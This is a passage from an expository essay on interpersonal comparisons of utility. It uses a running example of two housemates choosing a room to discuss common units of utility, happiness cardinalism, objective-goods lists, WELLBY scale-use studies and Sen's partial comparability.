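The regress doesn't affect the choice of room if, after some number of rounds, every exchange rate that anyone still defends is on the same side of 10/9. Suppose three friends disagree about how much weight Chloe should have on the scales in the table, and answer 35%, 40% and 50%. By the earlier formula, these weights give exchange rates of about 0.82, 0.88 and 1. All three are below 10/9, so any average of the friends' answers favours the workshop with the keyboard, and nobody has to decide how much weight each friend deserves.

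If two friends had instead answered 20% and 80%, the rates would be about 0.67 and 1.5. This range is smaller than the original 0.5 to 2, but it still includes 10/9, so Ana and Ben would need another round. If this happens in every round, the regress is vicious for their purpose. Narrowing the range is not enough, because it could keep shrinking around 10/9 forever, or stop shrinking at 1 to 1.2, which still includes 10/9.

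If Ana and Ben want the observers' opinions to explain what makes an exchange rate correct, the observers must also be able to form those opinions without knowing the correct rate. The three friends can do this using what they know about Chloe and the landlord. But asking more observers can't help, even if they all agree, if their preferences count as rational only when they match the correct rate and the correct rate depends on rational observers' preferences.

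## Looking for a unit outside anyone's preferences

More observers can't settle the exchange rate between Ana's utils and Ben's if they can rely only on their own preferences. A unit that didn't depend on anyone's preferences would stop the regress. People can compare their heights because a metre rule has the same length whoever uses it. In a 1957 passage that Caradonna and Raines quote, Luce and Raiffa complained that utility theory seemed to have no such "outside thing".

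### A measuring rod made of changes

Caradonna and Raines try to supply one by generalising quasilinear preferences, under which one more dollar adds one to everybody's utility. They keep the idea of a shared good but let it be something that no shop sells. A "virtual commodity" is a rule that turns any situation x into a new situation φₜ(x), which we can think of as x with t more units of something. It has to behave as a real good does:

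φ₀(x) = x, and φₛ(φₜ(x)) = φₛ₊ₜ(x).

Adding zero units leaves what someone has unchanged, and adding two units and then three has the same effect as adding five. Giving someone t more apples satisfies both conditions. So does multiplying everything they have by eᵗ, in which case adding 0.05 units gives them about 5% more of everything.

The commodity is a unit for Ana's utility if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

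whenever it is possible to add t units to x. People's utilities are comparable, in Caradonna and Raines's sense, if one commodity is a unit for all of them at once. Their zeros can still differ, so a common unit makes gains comparable but not levels.

Suppose the spare room will stay bare unless the landlord finds the money, and that a bare room gives Ana and Ben a utility of 0 each. Let one unit of the commodity move one percentage point of probability away from the bare room, half to option A (the piano) and half to option C (the workshop). Each unit then adds 0.005 to Ana's expected utility and 0.005 to Ben's. If both scales are multiplied by 200, each unit adds 1 to each person's expected utility. This gives the scales a common unit, so that one of Ana's utils equals one of Ben's.

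Caradonna and Raines also give a test for whether a set of utility functions has a common unit. Leaving aside a technical condition, the functions have one exactly when, in every situation, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. A person's gradient in a situation lists how fast her utility rises with each feature of it, such as the amount of each good. The functions fail the test if, in some situation, there are weights, some perhaps negative, that add up to 1 and make the weighted gradients cancel out. The weighted total of utilities would then stay the same under any small change. But a small change that raised everyone's utility by the same amount would raise that total by the same amount too, so no such change can exist.

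Once a group has a common unit, a planner must add up people's utilities if the planner meets Arrow's other conditions, treats people alike and uses only comparisons of gains. D'Aspremont and Gevers had proved much the same, but they assumed that gains were comparable, whereas here the commodity provides a reason for that assumption.

### Old rules in new units

Several seemingly rival rules are sums of utilities in different units. Suppose people choose among lotteries with money prizes and everyone prefers more money. One possible commodity is a shift of a fixed amount of probability from some prizes to others, in a direction everyone likes. Each unit of this commodity raises a given person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility by the same amount. Dividing each person's utility by their amount converts it to the common unit, and the sum is a weighted sum of the original utilities, as in Harsanyi's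 theorem. Harsanyi's weights were open because many such shifts are possible, and each implies its own weights.

If the commodity shifts probability from the smallest prize to the largest, it moves everyone from their worst outcome towards their best. Everyone's utility scale then has the same length, which gives relative utilitarianism.

Nash's product comes from measuring utility in units of a commodity that raises the chances of all prizes except the smallest by the same factor, taking the extra probability from the smallest. If those chances double, each person's expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, doubles too. Doubling must count as the same number of units for everyone, so the comparable utilities are the logarithms of these expected utilities. The option with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest product of these expected utilities.

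Caradonna and Raines prove that in a group with varied enough preferences, shifts, multiplications and mixtures of the two are the only common units for lotteries. This partly answers Weymark's question about why anyone should add von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities instead of, say, their squares, because in such a group the squares have no common unit. But someone who thinks well-being is a quantity in its own right has no reason to expect it to have such a unit.

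### Too few units, or too many

The even split between A and C gave an exchange rate of 1, so B, the workshop with the keyboard, wins by 1.1 to 1. Now suppose each percentage point is split 40% to A and 60% to C. A unit then adds 0.004 to Ana's expected utility and 0.006 to Ben's. These gains count as equal, so one of her utils is worth 0.006/0.004 = 1.5 of his. This is above the threshold of 10/9, so they should get the piano. Both commodities pass the test, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the even split. Caradonna and Raines accept that when a group has several common units, choosing one requires further economic or moral reasons.

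Other groups have no common units. If A, B and lotteries between them were the only possibilities, every change would help one housemate and hurt the other, so no change could add a unit to both utilities. Ana and Ben have common units because they would both give up other possibilities, such as the bare room or D (the music room with only the keyboard), for an even chance of A or B.

Even when a group has exactly one common unit, any two members with the same preferences must have the same utility function, apart from its zero. They therefore gain equally from every change, even if one is passionate and the other lukewarm. The unit is outside those preferences in the sense that we can describe it without mentioning them, but it can't measure any difference between people that their preferences leave out.

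### A tax that depends on the unit

Caradonna and Raines use an invented tax reform to show that the choice matters in practice. Three households have incomes of $1, $1 and $2, and spend them on fuel and food, which each cost $1 per unit. The first household spends 20% of its income on fuel, the second 50% and the third, the richest, 80%. Reform A raises the price of fuel by 10/23, and reform B raises the price of food by 10/17. Each reform brings in $1 if we ignore changes in what people buy.

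For a common unit, they use the commodity that gives a household proportionally more of everything. A household's loss is then the share of its income that it spends on the taxed good, times the price rise. The shares spent on fuel add up to 1.5, and so do the shares spent on food, so total welfare changes by

1.5 × (−10/23) = −15/23 ≈ −0.65 under A, and 1.5 × (−10/17) = −15/17 ≈ −0.88 under B.

The planner should tax fuel. If the planner instead adds money metrics, with reference prices of $2 for fuel and $1 for food, an extra dollar counts as $1.11 for the first household, $1.33 for the second and $1.67 for the third. It counts most for the third because that household buys mostly fuel, which is expensive at the reference prices. The totals are −1.55 for the fuel tax and −1.31 for the food tax, so the planner should tax food.

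These money metrics fail the gradient test. When a household has one unit of each good, the three gradients cancel under weights of 6, −9 and 4, which add up to 1. Caradonna and Raines conclude that summing the metrics is incoherent, and that anyone who defends the sum must bring in outside moral principles.

That is a fair criticism of the money metrics, but the case for taxing fuel also depends on a comparison between households. It assumes that 1% more of everything counts the same for rich and poor, which is Bernoulli's formula with the same constant for everyone. The fuel tax takes about 70 cents of its dollar from the richest household, and it comes out ahead in the common unit because measuring losses as proportions makes that household's loss count for less. A planner who added plain dollars at current prices would be indifferent between the taxes, since each costs the households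 $1 in total.

### Pleasure

Other theories start from something that people have more or less of, regardless of their preferences. The oldest candidate is pleasure, and its most persistent defender has been the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whose method of counting perceivable increments was described earlier. The textbook author Hal Varian asked what it could mean to like one bundle of goods twice as much as another. He suggested it might mean being willing to run twice as far for it or wait twice as long, but found no single meaning compelling. Ng answers in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* that it means getting twice as much happiness. He adds that happiness has a natural zero, where a person is neither enjoying nor suffering.

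Ng thinks everybody knows that preferences have amounts. You prefer your present situation to the same situation with an ant bite, and you prefer the ant bite to a pool of sulphuric acid. Someone who believed only in rankings could not say that the second preference is stronger. Pleasures can have amounts even though we often can't tell which of two is greater, just as water has a volume even when we can't judge which of two differently shaped containers holds more.

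Ng treats comparisons of two people's happiness as judgements of fact. Ben could agree that the piano would do more for Ana than the workshop would do for him, and still think he should have the room because he is worse off. They can use the judgement about gains to decide who gets the room only if they also accept a moral rule, such as maximising total happiness. This is a good reply to Robbins, who concluded too quickly that comparisons are moral judgements because there was no test for them, but it does not supply the test. Ng argues that evolution and studies of split-brain patients support a biological basis for the mind, which makes comparison possible in principle. He admits that measuring happiness is far harder in practice than finding out how people rank things.

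Because happiness is so hard to measure reliably, Ng recommends that governments mostly add up what people would pay, counting a dollar as a dollar whoever receives it. Under that rule, Ana's $900 outweighs Ben's $300 and they get the piano, although Ng's own theory gives no reason to think the piano would make them happier in total.

Ana might also deny that she is after pleasure. She may want to play a difficult sonata well even if years of practice would frustrate her. Ng believes that people ultimately want happiness and often misjudge what will bring it, and he cites evidence that lottery winners are no happier than other people. If Ana would soon get used to the piano, she would gain less from it than her choices suggest. But if she knows all this and still wants to play the sonata, a count of pleasure leaves out something she cares about.

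### Objective goods

A theory of well-being could instead list things that are good for anyone, such as health, education, freedom and friendship. Some of these are easy to compare between people. Education, for example, can be measured in years of schooling. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that dignity and the quality of someone's relationships are much harder to compare. He also repeats Arrow's observation that a list needs an index to combine its items into one number. If Ana values music above health and Ben does the opposite, it is not obvious why one index should fit both.

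A theorist might avoid the index by saying only that one person is better off than another if she has more of everything on the list. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in 2007 that this rule conflicts with letting people judge between their own possible lives. Suppose the list has two items, opportunities for music and opportunities for craft. Life X has 1 unit of music and 2 of craft, and life Y has 2 of music and 1 of craft. Ana prefers Y, even to a slightly improved X with 1.01 of music and 2.01 of craft. Ben prefers X, even to a slightly improved Y with 2.01 of music and 1.01 of craft.

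Ana is better off in Y than in the improved X, because she prefers Y. In the improved X, she would be better off than Ben in X, because she would have more of both goods. Ben is better off in X than in the improved Y, because he prefers X. In the improved Y, he would be better off than Ana in Y, because he would have more of both. Ana in Y would therefore be better off than herself. Even a small difference in taste is enough to produce this contradiction, so Pivato rejects this way of comparing people.

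We can escape the circle by overruling people's preferences, and sometimes that is reasonable. Few people think that a slave who has learned to be content is well off. Overruling preferences is less attractive for pianos and workbenches, where following the list would mean judging that Ana or Ben was wrong about their own hobbies.

### Points of life satisfaction

Some surveys ask people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives from 0 to 10, and let them decide what matters instead of giving them a list. Analysts use the answers to calculate well-being-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point on that scale for one person for one year, so raising two people by half a point for a year also counts as one WELLBY. The method treats a point as the same amount of well-being for everyone and at every level of the scale.

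Suppose that, compared with B, the piano would raise Ana's average rating from 7 to 7.6 and lower Ben's from 5 to 4.5. Over five years she would gain 3 WELLBYs and he would lose 2.5, so they should get the piano. The implied exchange rate is

(0.6/0.9) ÷ (0.5/1) ≈ 1.33,

because the move is worth 0.9 of her utils and one of his.

The Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates ways of improving well-being, asks whether "my 6/10" is the same as "your 6/10". Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tried to answer this by asking people questions that should have the same answer for everyone. In 2022 they surveyed American workers on the website Mechanical Turk, and 3,358 respondents passed their quality checks. Each person rated their own life on scales from 0 to 100 and answered 18 calibration questions on the same kind of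 scale. In nine of these, they rated something about a picture, such as how dark a grey circle was. In the other nine, they rated an imaginary situation, such as how well someone could remember things.

People who gave high numbers to the pictures also tended to give high numbers to their own lives, though the correlation was only 0.12. For the imaginary situations it was 0.39, which may be too high because people may have filled in missing details from their own lives. Benjamin and colleagues summarise each person's answering habits with two numbers. A "shifter" measures how far someone's answers are above or below other people's, and a "stretcher" measures how widely they spread. The shifters had a standard deviation of 7.87 points out of 100, and 95% of the stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6, where 1 is average.

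Shifters matter if Ana and Ben want to know who is better off, but they cancel out when we subtract one of a person's ratings from another, whereas stretchers do not. If Ana's stretcher is 1.2 and Ben's is 0.8, her gain of 0.6 is worth 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 points on the average person's scale, and his loss of 0.5 is worth 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The exchange rate falls to about 0.89, which favors the workshop. By the paper's estimates, about half of people have stretchers at least that far from the average.

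This is less of a problem for a policy that affects thousands of people. Age, income and other recorded characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% in stretchers, so most of the differences should average out in large groups. When Benjamin and colleagues corrected for scale use, the links between life satisfaction and these characteristics hardly changed, although some of the links with anxiety did. Averaging doesn't help when comparing only Ana and Ben. Even 18 questions measure one person's stretcher so imprecisely that Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting individual scores.

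The correction also assumes that people use numbers to rate their lives roughly as they do to rate circles and imaginary situations. It could not detect the possibility that worried Jevons, that everything Ana feels is a thousand times stronger than what Ben feels, because she might still call the circle exactly as dark as he does. The adjusted scores translate her reports into other people's way of reporting, and the paper deliberately avoids calling them true well-being.

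### Whether every point is the same size

Ana's gain is near the top of the scale and Ben's loss is near the middle. If the step from 4 to 5 is more than 1.2 times as large as the step from 7 to 8, his loss outweighs her gain even though they use the scale in the same way.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people about the size of the steps between numbers on a life-satisfaction scale. In April 2026 they surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States, who first rated their satisfaction with life and then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. An index of unevenness runs from 0, for equal steps, to 1, where a single step covers the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average was 0.174 after corrections for lack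 of effort. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal.

To find out how much this unevenness matters, the two economists re-ran the analyses in 73 published papers on well-being. Plausibly uneven steps could reverse the sign of about a quarter of the 28,522 estimates, but almost none of the statistically significant ones on which the papers based their conclusions. Ratios were much more fragile. For example, the income that would make up for unemployment could change a great deal. This is a problem for Ana and Ben, who already know that the piano is good for her and bad for him, and need a ratio.

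Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that many people use only a few focal numbers on the scale, and that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does. If Ben answers only 0, 5 or 10, his loss of half a point may not show up in his answers. Barrington-Leigh concludes that researchers have consistently underestimated how much extra income raises life satisfaction. This kind of error doesn't average out when a policy takes from people with one level of education and gives to people with another.

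Even equal steps might not deserve equal weight. The survey in *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) asks people how important it is to help someone up each step of the scale, with the move from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. A respondent who gave 60 to the move from 7 to 8 might think that the step is a smaller gain, or that someone at 7 has a weaker claim to help. A planner revising the WELLBY would need to know which reason the respondent had, because only the first is about how much people gain.

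### Settling for a range

Ana and Ben have some reason to use each of the proposed units, but none gives them an exchange rate they can rely on. They could stop looking for a single number and make a rough comparison instead. Amartya Sen suggested in 1970 that rough comparisons can be useful, and asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Suppose that half a million Romans each lost as many utils as Nero gained. The fire was then an improvement only if one of his utils was worth more than 500,000 of theirs, and people can reject that without knowing the precise exchange rate.

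Sen's rule, called partial comparability, starts from a range of exchange rates. One option is better than another if it has the larger total at every rate in the range. If one has the larger total at some rates and the other has it at others, the options stay unranked. The table applies the rule to two ranges.

| Comparison | Depends on whether | r between 0.8 and 1.5 | r between 0.8 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
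| A or B | r is above 10/9 | unranked | B |
| A or C | r is above 1 | unranked | unranked |
| B or D | r is below 2.5 | B | B |
| C or D | r is below 2 | C | C |

With the wider range, Ana and Ben can rule out C and D but can't choose between the piano and the workshop with the keyboard. With the narrower range, B wins. A and C are still unranked against each other, but this doesn't matter because B beats both.

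The rule gives more answers than the Pareto condition, which could never put C above D, and it assumes no more knowledge than people have. Its weakness is that a ranking can depend on exactly where the range ends. B ranks above A under the narrower range only because 1.1 is just below 10/9. If the landlord added a piano stool that raised Ana's utility for A from 1 to 1.01, the threshold would fall to about 1.099, and A and B would be unranked again. Anyone who defends the figure of 1.1 must therefore defend it to the second decimal place, though the rule was meant to make such precision unnecessary.

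Pivato suggests where the ranges come from. He describes a person by their state of mind as well as their physical circumstances, and assumes that two people's utilities are easier to compare the more alike their minds are. In one of his models, everyone has the same zero, and the sizes of two people's units differ by a factor of at most c^d, where d is the psychological distance between them and c is a constant above 1. Suppose the bare room is a true zero for both Ana and Ben, and c is 1.2. If the distance between them is 1, the exchange rate on their original scales is between 0.83 and 1.2, and A and B are unranked. If the distance is 0.5, the rate is between about 0.91 and 1.10, and they should choose B.

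Pivato supports the idea with comparisons that people make within their own lives. Ana may say that she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager, although she has changed a lot since then. Someone who decides to have therapy for depression is choosing between future selves with different desires. He thinks that if we can compare minds that far apart, we can probably compare some that belong to different people. The argument has some force, but a sceptic can reply that memory makes the difference, since Ana remembers being a teenager but has never been Ben. Putting a number on c also requires someone to judge how much two people's units could differ, although they don't need an exact rate.

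How Ana and Ben should handle an unranked pair depends on why it is unranked, and Pivato distinguishes two possibilities. There may be an exact exchange rate that they don't know, as when witnesses can't tell which of two distant events happened first. Or there may be no exact rate, as in special relativity, where some pairs of events have no order in time that all observers share.

If there is a rate, averaging the possible rates doesn't settle the choice, because the result depends on whose utils they average in, as it did with Chloe's and the landlord's opinions. Treating every number from 0.8 to 1.5 as equally likely gives an average of 1.15, which favours the piano, but doing the same with the range stated in Ana's utils favours the workshop with the keyboard. To use probabilities, they need evidence about which rates are more likely, which the range alone doesn't provide.

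If there is no exact rate, the probabilities don't refer to anything. Ana and Ben could then choose either A or B without being mistaken about total well-being, and they could reasonably decide by tossing a coin or giving the room to whoever lost their last argument.
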